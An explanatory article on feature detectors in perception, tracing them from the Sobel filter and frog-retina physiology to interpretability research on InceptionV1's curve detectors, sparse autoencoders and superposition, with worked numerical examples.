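# Feature detectors in machine perception: how networks extract usable information from images, sound and text

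## What a feature detector is

A feature detector is a part of a system that responds when a particular pattern, called a feature, is present in its input. A feature can be as simple as the boundary between a dark and a bright area or as abstract as a friendly tone in a letter. Physiologists used the term for nerve cells, and engineers adopted it for small calculations in image-processing programs. It now also covers the internal parts of artificial neural networks, which learn their calculations from examples. Because nobody specifies which patterns these networks should detect, researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, have to find the detectors after training, work out what each one responds to, and test whether the rest of the network uses it.

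### What the system receives

A learning system receives only numbers. A photograph is a grid of pixel values, usually whole numbers from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness). A colour photograph has three such grids, so at 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image networks, it contains 150,528 numbers. A sound recording is a sequence of samples, each a reading of air pressure, and speech systems commonly take 16,000 of them per second. For text, a program splits the writing into tokens, often words or parts of words, and replaces each with a whole-number code from a fixed list.

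These numbers contain the whole input, but almost no useful question can be answered from any one of them, and comparing them one by one is misleading. For example, a three-by-three patch of pixels with a faint vertical edge might have values of 10 in the left and middle columns and 60 in the right column. If brighter light adds 50 to every pixel, the edge is the same, but the values differ from the originals by 450 in total. The original patch differs from a blank patch of 10s by only 150, so a program that compared raw values would judge it more similar to the blank patch than to the same edge in brighter light. Small shifts in time cause a similar problem for sound, since a recording of a vowel that starts a few thousandths of a second later has different values at nearly every position. Comparing token codes is even less useful because their order is mostly arbitrary, so code 5,000 may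 stand for a chemical term and code 5,001 for half a surname.

The useful information lies in relations among many numbers. A detector is a calculation that turns one such relation into a single value.

### A detector for vertical edges

The simplest feature detector multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the products and subtracts a threshold. It outputs the difference if it is positive and zero otherwise. In symbols, the output is max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ − t), where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights and t the threshold.

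The Sobel filter, which dates from 1968 and is still in everyday use, is a set of weights for a three-by-three patch. The weights are −1, −2, −1 in the left column, zeros in the middle and 1, 2, 1 in the right. The weighted sum measures how much brighter the right side is than the left, with the middle row counting double. If the pixels are 10 in the left and middle columns and 200 in the right, the right column contributes 4 × 200 = 800 and the left −4 × 10 = −40, for a sum of 760.

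| Patch of nine pixels | Weighted sum | Output with a threshold of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Columns 10, 10, 200 | 760 | 260 |
| The same patch, every pixel 50 higher | 760 | 260 |
| Columns 10, 10, 390 (twice the contrast) | 1,520 | 1,020 |
| Every pixel 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rows 10, 10, 200 (a horizontal edge) | 0 | 0 |
| Columns 200, 10, 10 (bright to dark) | −760 | 0 |
| A diagonal edge between 10 and 210 | 600 | 100 |
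| Columns 10, 10, 160 | 600 | 100 |

Extra light no longer changes the output, because the weights add up to zero and the added 50s cancel. A uniform patch and a horizontal edge both produce zero, because their left and right columns are identical. The threshold removes the response to an edge that runs from bright to dark, so a system that must detect both bright-to-dark and dark-to-bright edges needs a second detector with the signs reversed.

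Doubling the contrast, however, doubles the sum (the value 390 needs an image format with a wider range than 0 to 255), so the output is ambiguous. A sum of 600 may come from a fairly weak vertical edge or from a strong diagonal one that fits the weights less well. The sum equals the length of the weight vector, times the length of the patch vector after subtracting its average brightness, times the cosine of the angle between the two. Only the cosine measures fit. It is about 0.82 for the vertical edges in the table that run from dark to bright, whatever their contrast, and about 0.61 for the diagonal one. Most detectors in trained networks output the plain weighted sum, which combines fit and strength in one number. A high value alone is therefore weak evidence that the input matches the pattern closely.

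### From the frog's retina to learned detectors

The idea that single units respond to meaningful patterns came from physiology. In 1953 Horace Barlow recorded from the frog's retina and found cells that responded best to a stimulus about the size of a fly within striking distance. He thought it hard to avoid calling them fly detectors. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) described a method for studying single fibres of the optic nerve. The researchers looked for the stimulus that produced the most activity in a fibre, then for the aspect of it that kept the response steady while everything else varied. People who study artificial networks still follow both steps. The frog's fibres responded mostly to the local pattern of variation in the light, not its intensity, and Lettvin and colleagues sorted them into four types. One type responded to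 small convex dark shapes and became famous as the bug detector.

Also in 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported cells in the visual cortex of cats that responded to a bar of light at one particular angle and much less to round spots. They proposed that such a cell responds this way because it pools the output of many simpler cells whose small fields of view lie along a line. Such pooling is close to a weighted sum, and it suggested that more complex detectors could be built by stacking simpler ones.

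In the same year, Oliver Selfridge turned the stacking into a design for a machine called Pandemonium. One stage records the image, and many feature units then work on it in parallel, one for short straight lines, one for curves and so on. Each letter has its own unit, whose output rises with the number of its features that are present, and a last stage picks the letter with the largest output. The design predicts that readers will confuse R with P, which share most of their parts, and experiments with hard-to-read letters mostly found errors of this sort. The weights between features and letters could be learned from corrections, but the designer chose the features. W. Doyle built a system on this plan with more than 30 feature analysers and a few hundred training letters, and it recognised close to 90% of letters in styles and sizes that were new to it.

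Computer vision kept that division of labour for decades. David Lowe's SIFT method of 1999 described the area around a point in an image with 128 numbers, which measure how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions in each of sixteen small cells. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs used similar measurements in 2005 to find pedestrians. Both methods refined the approach of the Sobel filter, and only the classifier that took these measurements as input was learned.

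Kunihiko Fukushima's Neocognitron of 1980 had already extended learning to lower layers. Following Hubel and Wiesel's account of the cortex, it alternated layers of pattern-matching cells, which learned their weights from examples, with layers that tolerated small shifts. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes. Such a network applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image, as the Sobel filter does, but it learns those weights. Training traces each error at the output back through the layers and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. In 2012 a much larger network of this type, AlexNet, won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus then made pictures of what its filters had learned. Nobody had built an edge detector into the network, but its early layers detected edges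 and its deeper ones responded to increasingly complex patterns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

The physiological evidence has become less clear-cut. In a study published in *Nature* on 15 July 2026, Lorenzo Posani, Shuqi Wang and colleagues examined more than 14,000 neurons in 43 regions of the mouse cortex, recorded while the mice performed the same decision-making task. SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible* reports clearly specialized neurons in primary sensory regions, such as the one for vision. In regions further along, most neurons responded to mixtures of sensory information, movement and choice. *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, adds that any one of these variables is hard to decode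 from a single neuron, though populations of neurons encode them well.

*Deciphering neuronal variability across states reveals dynamic sensory encoding*, a separate study of the mouse visual system, found a similar gradient. Properties of the stimulus were the best predictor for 39.6% of units in the primary visual area but only 21.3% in one of the higher areas. The older picture may come partly from the recording method. Critics of the specialist view told The Transmitter, in *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, that a single electrode lowered into the brain tends to miss the quieter neighbours of a striking cell, which respond to a range of things. A cell's preference can also change. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, found that face-selective cells in macaques shift within a single response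 from detecting faces in general to telling individual faces apart. The mouse result from Posani's group rests on one species and one task, and the group has yet to show how far it holds in humans. Still, it raises doubts about looking for every feature in single cells, and artificial networks raise the same doubts.

### What carries a feature

In an artificial network, a part's activation is the number or list of numbers it produces for a given input. Four kinds of things in such a network can represent a feature.

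- A neuron is one hidden unit, usually a weighted sum followed by a threshold or a smoother function of the same kind, and its activation is a single number.
- A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, which is to say a vector in activation space, where each neuron of a layer is one axis.
- An SAE feature is one unit of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large set, together with the direction that the unit adds back.
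- A feature manifold is a curve or surface in activation space along which some quantity varies continuously.

The difference between a neuron and a direction is easy to miss, and a small case from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, makes it concrete. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, and each neuron carries one of them. Rotate the arrangement by 45 degrees. When only feature A is present, with strength 1, both neurons now read 0.71. When only feature B is present, they read −0.71 and 0.71. Someone who inspected the neurons one at a time would conclude that each responds to two unrelated things. But adding the two readings and multiplying by 0.71 gives back feature A exactly, with no trace of B. The information is intact and the features still lie at right angles to each other. It is only that neither of them lies along a neuron.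 (A network may also store more features than it has neurons, on directions that overlap, and then the recovery is no longer exact.)

Whether features tend to line up with neurons depends on where in the network one looks. Barez and colleagues point out that inside a layer that applies a threshold to each neuron separately, the individual neuron has a special status, because rotating the layer would change the result. The residual stream has no such operation. This is the central store of a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. The network first replaces each token code with a long list of numbers from a learned table. Every later layer reads the current list at that token, computes something, and adds the outcome to it. The residual stream after a given layer is therefore the original list plus everything the layers have added so far:

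h(ℓ) = h(0) + the sum of the outputs of layers 1 to ℓ

Models that process images also keep a running list of numbers, the residual stream, for each patch of the picture. No position in the list has a built-in role, so researchers have to search it for directions or more complicated shapes that correspond to features. Directions work well for many features. Barez and colleagues treat the claim that features are directions as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

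A second confusion is that "feature" has two meanings. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that researchers use it both for a property of the input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment, and for the neuron or direction inside the model that stands for that property. Philosophers call the first the content of a representation and the second its vehicle. Asking which properties of the world a model represents is a different research question from asking what physical form a given representation takes. Definitions of "feature" also differ. For Barez and colleagues, a feature is a geometric structure in activation space that must both predict a concept and have a causal effect on behaviour connected with it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the word for any subspace of the activations, whose meaning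 is still to be shown. The plainest usage is "feature" for the pattern and "detector" for whatever carries it. "SAE feature" is an exception because it names a carrier, but the term is too well established to replace.

### How strong a claim the evidence allows

Finding what carries a feature in a network does not show what that carrier does, and much of the disagreement in the field comes from treating these as the same step. In their survey, Shi and colleagues grade claims about features by the evidence each claim needs.

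The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that some way of predicting the feature from the activations does better than a prediction that ignores them. This is easy to satisfy because a network's early layers contain nearly all the information in the input in some form.

A stronger claim is that a stated kind of reader can recover the feature with a stated accuracy. The kind of reader matters. Suppose a reader must use the Sobel sum before the threshold to tell whether a patch contains a vertical edge in either direction. The sum is 760 for a dark-to-bright edge, −760 for a bright-to-dark edge and 0 for a blank patch. If the two kinds of edge are equally common, a linear reader, which can only multiply the sum by a constant and add another, does no better than guessing the average, but a reader that ignores the sign gets every case right. Researchers usually test for read-out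 with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations with labelled examples. Most probes are linear, so a failed probe of this kind doesn't show that the feature is missing.

The next claim is that a method has identified the exact direction that carries the feature. A probe can succeed without doing this, because it only needs some direction that separates its examples. Joshi and colleagues give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. No analysis of such texts can distinguish the sentiment direction from the topic direction, however accurate its predictions are. Distinguishing them requires data in which one varies without the other. For methods that rebuild activations, Shi and colleagues also list the claim that the model behaves as before when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. A method can pass this test and still give a wrong account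 of how the original network reaches its answer.

To claim that a network uses a feature, one has to change the feature and watch the behaviour. Two common ways to do this are ablation and steering. Ablation switches off a neuron or feature by setting its activation to zero or to its average value. Steering adds to or fixes a feature's activation during a run. In the simplest version, one adds a multiple of the feature's direction, so that the activation vector h becomes h + αw, where w is the direction and α sets the strength. Barez and colleagues assess such experiments by necessity, sufficiency and specificity. Necessity is the share of performance lost when the component is removed: if a model answers 80% of a set of questions correctly, and 20% after an ablation, the score is 0.75. Sufficiency is the share that remains when only the component keeps its normal activations and everything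 else gets neutral ones. Specificity compares the effect on the behaviour in question with the effect on others, since an ablation that damages everything doesn't show what the component does for that behaviour. They also recommend ablating random components of the same size for comparison. An ablation that has no effect doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the component, because later parts of a network sometimes make up for what was removed.

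A feature that can be read accurately cannot always be used to control behaviour. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which a probe was highly accurate but steering along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour. They use the example of a language model refusing a harmful request. If certain activations predict refusal, that supports only the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer, because something else in an earlier layer may cause both the activations and the refusal. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the activations do affect refusal under the conditions tested, but they may not be the only mechanism, and the effect may not hold for new kinds of prompt. Barez and colleagues similarly note that even when a direction steers refusal successfully, other structures with the same effect may remain undiscovered.

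The strongest claim about a detector is that its description predicts new cases, including the results of interventions that weren't used to develop it. For the Sobel filter, the label "vertical-edge detector" fits the first six rows of the table, apart from the bright-to-dark edge that the threshold removes. A thin bright vertical line, with columns 10, 200 and 10, has a vertical edge on each side, so by that label the filter should respond strongly. But the left and right columns are equal, so they cancel and the sum is 0. This failure is easy to explain in a filter with nine weights, but a neuron in a large network may have thousands, and its inputs are themselves the outputs of other detectors. Researchers often have only a short label for such a neuron, and they can find out where it fails only by testing it on inputs they didn't use to choose it.

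## Curve detectors in the image network InceptionV1

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network with about 10,000 neurons that Google researchers published in 2014. Although it was trained only to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into categories, including about a hundred breeds of dog, ten neurons in an early layer called mixed3b came to detect curves. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries at one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. A team at OpenAI expected to understand these neurons in a week but spent months on them.

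Researchers chose to study curves partly because of a dispute over what image networks detect. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes sceptics who thought that these networks respond mainly to texture or imperceptible patterns, and that earlier reports of meaningful neurons were mistakes. Almost everyone accepted that the first layer detects edges, but many doubted that later layers detect ears or faces. Curves are more complex than edges but simpler than ears or faces. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) adds two practical reasons for studying them. A program can draw curves to any specification, and only a few layers separate layer 3b from the pixels, so researchers can trace every connection back to the input.

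Saying that a neuron detects curves can mean several things. The neuron may respond to curves themselves or to something that tends to accompany them, and to curves in general or only to those of a certain size, colour or texture. It may also have a second, unrelated function. The ten neurons together may or may not cover every orientation. The team made a separate claim on each point, and each claim needed different tests.

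### Images optimised to excite a neuron

Feature visualisation starts from noise and builds an image that activates a given neuron as strongly as possible. At each step it calculates for every pixel whether a slightly higher or lower value would raise the neuron's activation, and it shifts all the pixels accordingly. Training a network uses the same kind of calculation to change the weights instead of the images.

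Optimising an image to raise the activation of a curve detector in layer 3b reliably produces a curve at the neuron's orientation. When a photograph excites a neuron, any of the photograph's many properties could be responsible, whereas the optimisation adds only what raises the activation. If the neuron responded to clocks, one would expect hands and numerals to appear. The images were still all curves when the team added a term that favours variety among them. For another InceptionV1 neuron, the same technique produces cat whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

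So the curve itself causes the response. But an optimised image is an extreme case and does not show what causes the weak and moderate responses, which could reflect a second function. The images also contain short lines that stick out from the curve at right angles, which the label "curve detector" does not predict. The neurons respond a little more when such lines are present. Cammarata's team calls this combing and found it in other networks too. The network may have learned it from wheel spokes and clock-face markings, or because it helps detect fur, or it may be a by-product of how the network builds its curve detectors. None of these explanations is clearly better than the others.

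### Photographs at every level of activation

The team studied how the neurons respond to ImageNet photographs, focusing on one neuron, 3b:379. Like the simple detector of nine weights, this neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs zero if the result is negative. The sum averages about −200, and the neuron fires, meaning its output is positive, in only 11% of cases. Strong responses are much rarer, since their frequency falls exponentially as the activation rises.

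Photographs with curves much like the optimised image activate the neuron most strongly. Curves that are too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise imperfect activate it weakly. Sums near zero mostly come from straight lines and images without arcs, and the most negative sums come from curves rotated by more than 45 degrees. This gradual decline is better evidence of what 3b:379 detects than its top-activating photographs alone, which would have been misleading because many of them show clocks.

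Cammarata and colleagues used attribution to examine the clock photographs. The sum for 3b:379 has one term for each neuron and position in the previous layer, equal to that neuron's activation times the weight of the connection. The largest terms therefore show which parts of the photograph drove the response. Feature visualisation can turn all the terms into a picture, and for these photographs the pictures showed curves.

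Cammarata then labelled more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations. The sample contained a fixed number from each 100-unit band of activation, and the labels were curve, imperfect curve, opposing curve and unrelated. The labels separated cleanly by activation, but many photographs that Cammarata had marked as unrelated also made the neuron fire weakly. Attribution pictures, which show what drove the neuron, contained faint curves for many of these photographs. Cammarata had found such curves hard to judge because looking at hundreds of curves produces afterimages, and the team suggests that the neuron outperforms people in such cases. That conclusion needs some care, because the neuron's inputs are mostly line and curve detectors, so the attribution pictures would tend to contain lines and curves in any case.

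Base rates are also a problem, because strong responses are so rare that, by the team's estimate, most photographs classed as curves produce a weak response or none. Labelling errors probably explain part of this, since weak cases are so common that even a small error rate among them produces more mislabelled images than there are strong cases. The team therefore measured how much each level of activation contributes to the neuron's average output. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 in 10% of cases and of 500 in 0.5%. The weak responses are twenty times as common, but they contribute only 1 to the average, while the strong ones contribute 2.5. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379. The team attributes the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the neuron by mistake. That may well be right, but 55% doesn't exclude a minor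 second function, and Olah and colleagues concede that some other stimulus could still excite the neurons rarely or weakly.

### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

Photographs don't come labelled with the orientation and radius of their curves, so the team drew curves and varied both. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers have tested cells with drawn shapes for decades. Some of the drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference, so the neurons do not depend on how curves look in ImageNet.

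The curve detectors respond to a wide range of radii. Tight curves activate them over a wider range of orientations, because a tight curve contains more directions than a flat one (a full circle contains all of them). When the neurons were tested on the drawings, changes in orientation or radius that a person can barely notice sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations, so a neuron may give quite different values for two curves that look the same.

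A curve detector also responds weakly to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations. To test whether it responds to any shape with the right orientation, the team drew angles made of two straight lines. The neuron responded weakly when either line matched part of its preferred curve, and more strongly when the whole angle came closest to that curve. As the team rounded off the corner in steps, the response rose each time.

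To test whether the ten neurons detect the same thing at different angles, the team took photographs that excite one of them, rotated the photographs, and recorded the activations of all ten. Each neuron's tuning curve, a plot of its activation against angle, has a single bump around its own orientation, and as one neuron's activation falls, the next one's rises. The bumps leave two large gaps and some smaller ones in the full circle of orientations. The team noted that certain other neurons, which respond to curves in two very different orientations, help to fill these gaps.

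### How the network builds a curve detector

All these tests examine only the neuron's inputs and outputs. The network's weights are also available, and they show how the neuron computes its output. The first layer contains edge detectors at many angles, similar to rotated Sobel filters. The next layers combine edges into lines and small curves, and layer 3a, just before 3b, contains line detectors and early curve detectors. The early curve detectors also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees.

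A neuron in 3b has a five-by-five grid of weights for each neuron in 3a, with one weight for each relative position. (The network does this in two steps. Olah and colleagues multiply the weights of the two steps together, which ignores a threshold between them.) When the early detector has the same orientation as the one in 3b, the positive weights form an arc, with small negative or zero weights around it. So at each point along the curve, a short piece tangent to it raises the sum. If the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative. If it is slightly rotated, the positive weights are stronger on the side of the arc that it fits better.

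An invented example shows why this works. An arc passes through five points, where its direction is 20, 10, 0, −10 and −20 degrees. At each point, a line detector outputs 1 for a line in exactly its direction, 0.5 for a line 10 degrees off and 0 for anything further off. The curve detector adds the outputs of the five line detectors that match the arc. It subtracts the outputs of those that match an arc bending the other way, except at the middle point, where both arcs have the same direction. The example ignores the slight differences in position between the three shapes.

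| Shape | Added | Subtracted | Sum | Output with a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arc itself | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| A straight line at 0 degrees | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The arc bending the other way | 1 | 4 | −3 | 0 |

The order matches the one from the photographs for 3b:379, with curves at the top, straight lines near the threshold and opposing curves far below it. Angles also fit, since one arm supplies tangents for only part of the arc. The subtraction probably also helps remove the weak response to reversed curves, which occurs in 3a but not in 3b.

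The weights of curve detectors for different orientations are roughly rotated copies of one another, so explaining one neuron largely explains the family. The researchers found nothing in the weights to suggest that anything other than curves makes the neurons fire. This supports the claim that the neurons only detect curves, although the researchers do not understand the role of many small weights.

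The curve detectors connect to the next layer, 4a, which combines them into detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. Simple labels don't fit some neurons in this layer. Neuron 4a:406, for example, appears to detect upward-facing curves, with odd extra responses at two other angles. Only photographs reveal that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant.

### Writing the weights by hand

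If the account of the wiring is right, it should be possible to build a curve detector from it. The team did this without copying the network's weights. In a conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) describes a small Python program that filled in roughly 50,000 weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, from the pixels to the curve detectors. A short program can do this because so many of the weights are rotated copies of others. According to Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, the hand-made neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations of drawn curves.

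The team then replaced the original neurons in InceptionV1 with the hand-made ones. Neel Nanda reports in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in the field, that this mostly recovered the network's original performance. This is stronger evidence about the network than the drawn curves, because the later layers had learned to work with the original neurons and now had to work with substitutes. But ten neurons out of 10,000 may contribute little to the network's accuracy, so it might also do fairly well without any curve detectors. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how much of the accuracy lost by removing the detectors is restored by the substitutes.

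The hand-made version also does not handle colours and textures as the natural detectors do, and Nanda lists as an open question how much performance a version with colour would recover. Nobody had yet applied causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces every activation that should be irrelevant under an explanation with one from another image and checks whether the behaviour survives.

### Curve detectors that no neuron carries

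The known curve detectors leave gaps in the ring of orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers. In layer 3b, Gorton used only the branch with five-by-five weights, where the known curve detectors are concentrated, and gave the autoencoder eight times as many units as the branch has neurons. The training data came from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, with a bias towards large activations because most positions show background and activate the network very little.

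Gorton then repeated the test with drawn curves. Some SAE features closely matched the known neurons. Others responded to curves at several of the orientations where the layer has no curve neuron.

These detectors are directions in activation space, and inspecting neurons one by one doesn't reveal them. Gorton also looked at neurons that respond to curves in two very different orientations. One of them had three main features: a detector for each curve and a third that responded to both. The third looked like a failure of the method, so Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active units. As the penalty rose, the feature for both curves shrank and the single-curve features grew.

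Other layers had similar cases. A second-layer neuron that earlier work had left uncategorised split into features for brightness gradients at various angles, colour contrast and edges. In 3b, a neuron for boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. In the 2020 talk, Olah had asked whether some features stay hidden because they are always small parts of many neurons. This seems to be true of some curve features, the family the researchers knew best, so a list of what each neuron detects is not a complete list of what a layer detects.

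Gorton calls the paper a very early report and gives examples without a systematic count. Gorton shows what the new features respond to but does not remove or change them to see whether later layers use them. Orientation varies continuously, so an autoencoder with more units might divide the range of orientations more finely and find still more "missing" detectors. It is therefore safer to conclude that the layer represents curves at these orientations than that it contains a particular number of further detectors.

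### Other networks and other features

Olah and colleagues found neurons similar to InceptionV1's curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and in models trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, though they call this evidence anecdotal. *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* argues that accounts of networks in which each feature is a sum of simpler parts, such as a curve made of line segments, are incomplete because they neglect inhibition. This is a fair criticism of the short explanation of curve detectors, but the detailed account includes inhibition from opposed curves. In the example above, the subtraction doubles the gap between the arc and its opposite, from 4 to 8.

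Inhibition is also easier to interpret for curves than for most features. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) compares the images that most excite and most inhibit random features in several layers of InceptionV1. The two images look related in early layers, as a curve and its opposite do, but the pairings look arbitrary in late layers, so knowing what excites a late neuron gives little idea of what suppresses it.

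People would have guessed in advance that a network might detect curves, so the same researchers also tested their methods on a less obvious family of neurons. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in 3a that respond where fine detail on one side meets a smooth area on the other, as at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. The researchers could again render test images and vary the angle. Such work takes a lot of effort. In 2020 the team understood about 3,000 of the network's 10,000 neurons quite well, but very few in as much depth as the curve detectors. Later researchers have tried to automate the search for circuits. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) follows the example of the curve work and removes connections until only those that a feature needs remain. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) traces circuits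 for higher-level visual concepts by measuring how sensitive neurons are to one another.

The case for curve detectors is so convincing because researchers could test them on synthetic images. Orientation and radius describe most of what matters about a simple curve, so a program can draw the whole range and record the response to each. Automation doesn't supply an equivalent test for a dog's head, which can't be described so briefly. Olah and colleagues suggest rendering a three-dimensional model of one from many angles, but they admit that several of their methods become laborious for abstract features. They expect reading the weights, which doesn't require synthetic images, to remain practical in later layers. However, this method requires the neurons on both ends of a connection to have a clear meaning, and many neurons in InceptionV1 respond to several unrelated things.

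## The neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts

Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, five layers above the curve detectors, responds strongly to photographs of cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues presented it in 2020 as an example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several apparently unrelated things. They argued that it does not detect some subtle property shared by cats and cars, because its feature visualisation shows cat whiskers, furry legs and car fronts. The neuron became a standard illustration, and introductions such as AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* taught it as a case of unrelated features.

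A neuron can respond to different pictures and still have one meaning. InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two separate pathways, which inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to both. Olah's group regards these later neurons as unproblematic, because "dog head" describes everything they respond to. A neuron counts as polysemantic only if no such description exists, so classifying a neuron as polysemantic depends partly on how hard someone has looked for one.

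Polysemantic neurons make a network's weights hard to interpret. Suppose neuron 4e:55 has a positive weight to a later neuron that responds to tabby cats and taxis. That weight may help to detect tabbies, taxis, or both, and it also makes every cat count slightly as evidence of a taxi. If both neurons had five meanings, the weight would combine 25 connections that nobody could examine separately. Ablation has the same problem because switching off 4e:55 removes evidence about cats and cars together.

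### The car feature in the dog detectors

A second finding from 2020 suggested that the mixing was not accidental. Layer 4c contains a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Olah and colleagues expected to find another car detector in the next layer, but the car neuron connected to several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. The network already had a neuron for cars alone and then combined its signal with others. The researchers called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks. It works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, because a later layer can still distinguish them.

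Suppose four neurons each detect a different breed of dog, with an activation of 1 when that breed is present, and a car gives all four an activation of 0.5. A neuron in a later layer can detect the car by adding the four activations, subtracting 1.5 and setting any negative result to zero. Its output is 0.5 for a car and zero for a single dog. The network can therefore detect the car even though no neuron in the earlier layer is dedicated to it. But the activations for two dogs of different breeds also add up to 2, so the later neuron would falsely detect a car.

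### Superposition in a toy model

The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles, but the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially with n, so a wide layer could hold a great many features that interfere only slightly. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied this hypothesis in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to understand completely.

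The toy network receives a list x of feature strengths, compresses it into a shorter list and tries to rebuild the original:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that represents one feature in the shorter list, Wx. Multiplying Wx by Wᵀ measures how far it points along each feature's direction, b adds a constant to each result, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. The experimenters also set the sparsity S, the probability that a feature is absent from a given input.

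With five features and two hidden numbers, how many features the network stores depends on S. When every feature is always present, it gives the two most important ones directions at right angles and ignores the other three. As features become rarer, it stores four of them as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. When they are rarer still, it stores all five as the corners of a pentagon. A Cambridge poster, also titled *Toy Models of Superposition*, shows the same sequence. It also shows that without the ReLU, the network stores only two features even when each is present in one input out of a thousand. The ReLU matters because its threshold can remove small amounts of interference.

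The pentagon's five directions have length 1 and lie 72 degrees apart. A feature's reading is the sum, over the active features, of the cosines of the angles between their directions and its own, plus the constant b. The cosine is 1 for the feature itself, 0.309 for its two neighbours and −0.809 for the other two features. Setting b to −0.309 exactly cancels the interference from one neighbour.

| Active features (strength 1) | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
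|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single active feature reads 0.691, which is too low but still clear. Two active neighbours both read exactly the right value. Features 1 and 3, which are not neighbours, nearly cancel when both are active, and each reads 1 − 0.809 − 0.309, which is below zero. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.309 from each, so it reads 0.309 after the subtraction even though it is absent. When all five features are active, their directions sum to zero.

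Whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features coincide. An alternative network could store two of the five features perfectly and drop the rest. If all five are equally important and only one is active, the pentagon's squared error is always about 0.095, while the alternative's averages 0.6 because it misses the feature completely three times out of five. If all five are active, the pentagon's error is 5 and the alternative's is 3. When each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, inputs with a single active feature are 99 times as common as inputs with exactly two active features that are not neighbours, and the pentagon is much better.

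Superposition makes neurons polysemantic. If one of the two hidden neurons lies along feature 1, it has an activation of 1 for that feature, 0.309 for features 2 and 5 and −0.809 for features 3 and 4, so someone studying it alone would find that it responds to all five features. But polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Two features at right angles produce mixed responses if they are rotated away from the neurons, even though two neurons are enough to represent both. Barez and colleagues also cite a 2024 result that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for all the features. Superposition would therefore explain the mixed responses of 4e:55, but those responses don't prove that it occurs.

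The basic toy model also leaves out resemblance between features. Its features are independent, so the network has nothing to generalise over. In photographs, however, a fox looks like a cat, and a car seen from one corner shares its shape with other objects.

### A V shape

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong diagnosis for InceptionV1. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 account and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, Cammarata describes looking at the cat and car images and wondering what single thing they might show. Cammarata's answer was a V shape, because a cat's face narrows towards the chin and a car seen at an angle comes to a point at the front.

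HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train also excite the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds V-shaped flames and fox faces to the images that excite it. Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons of this kind in InceptionV1, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share.

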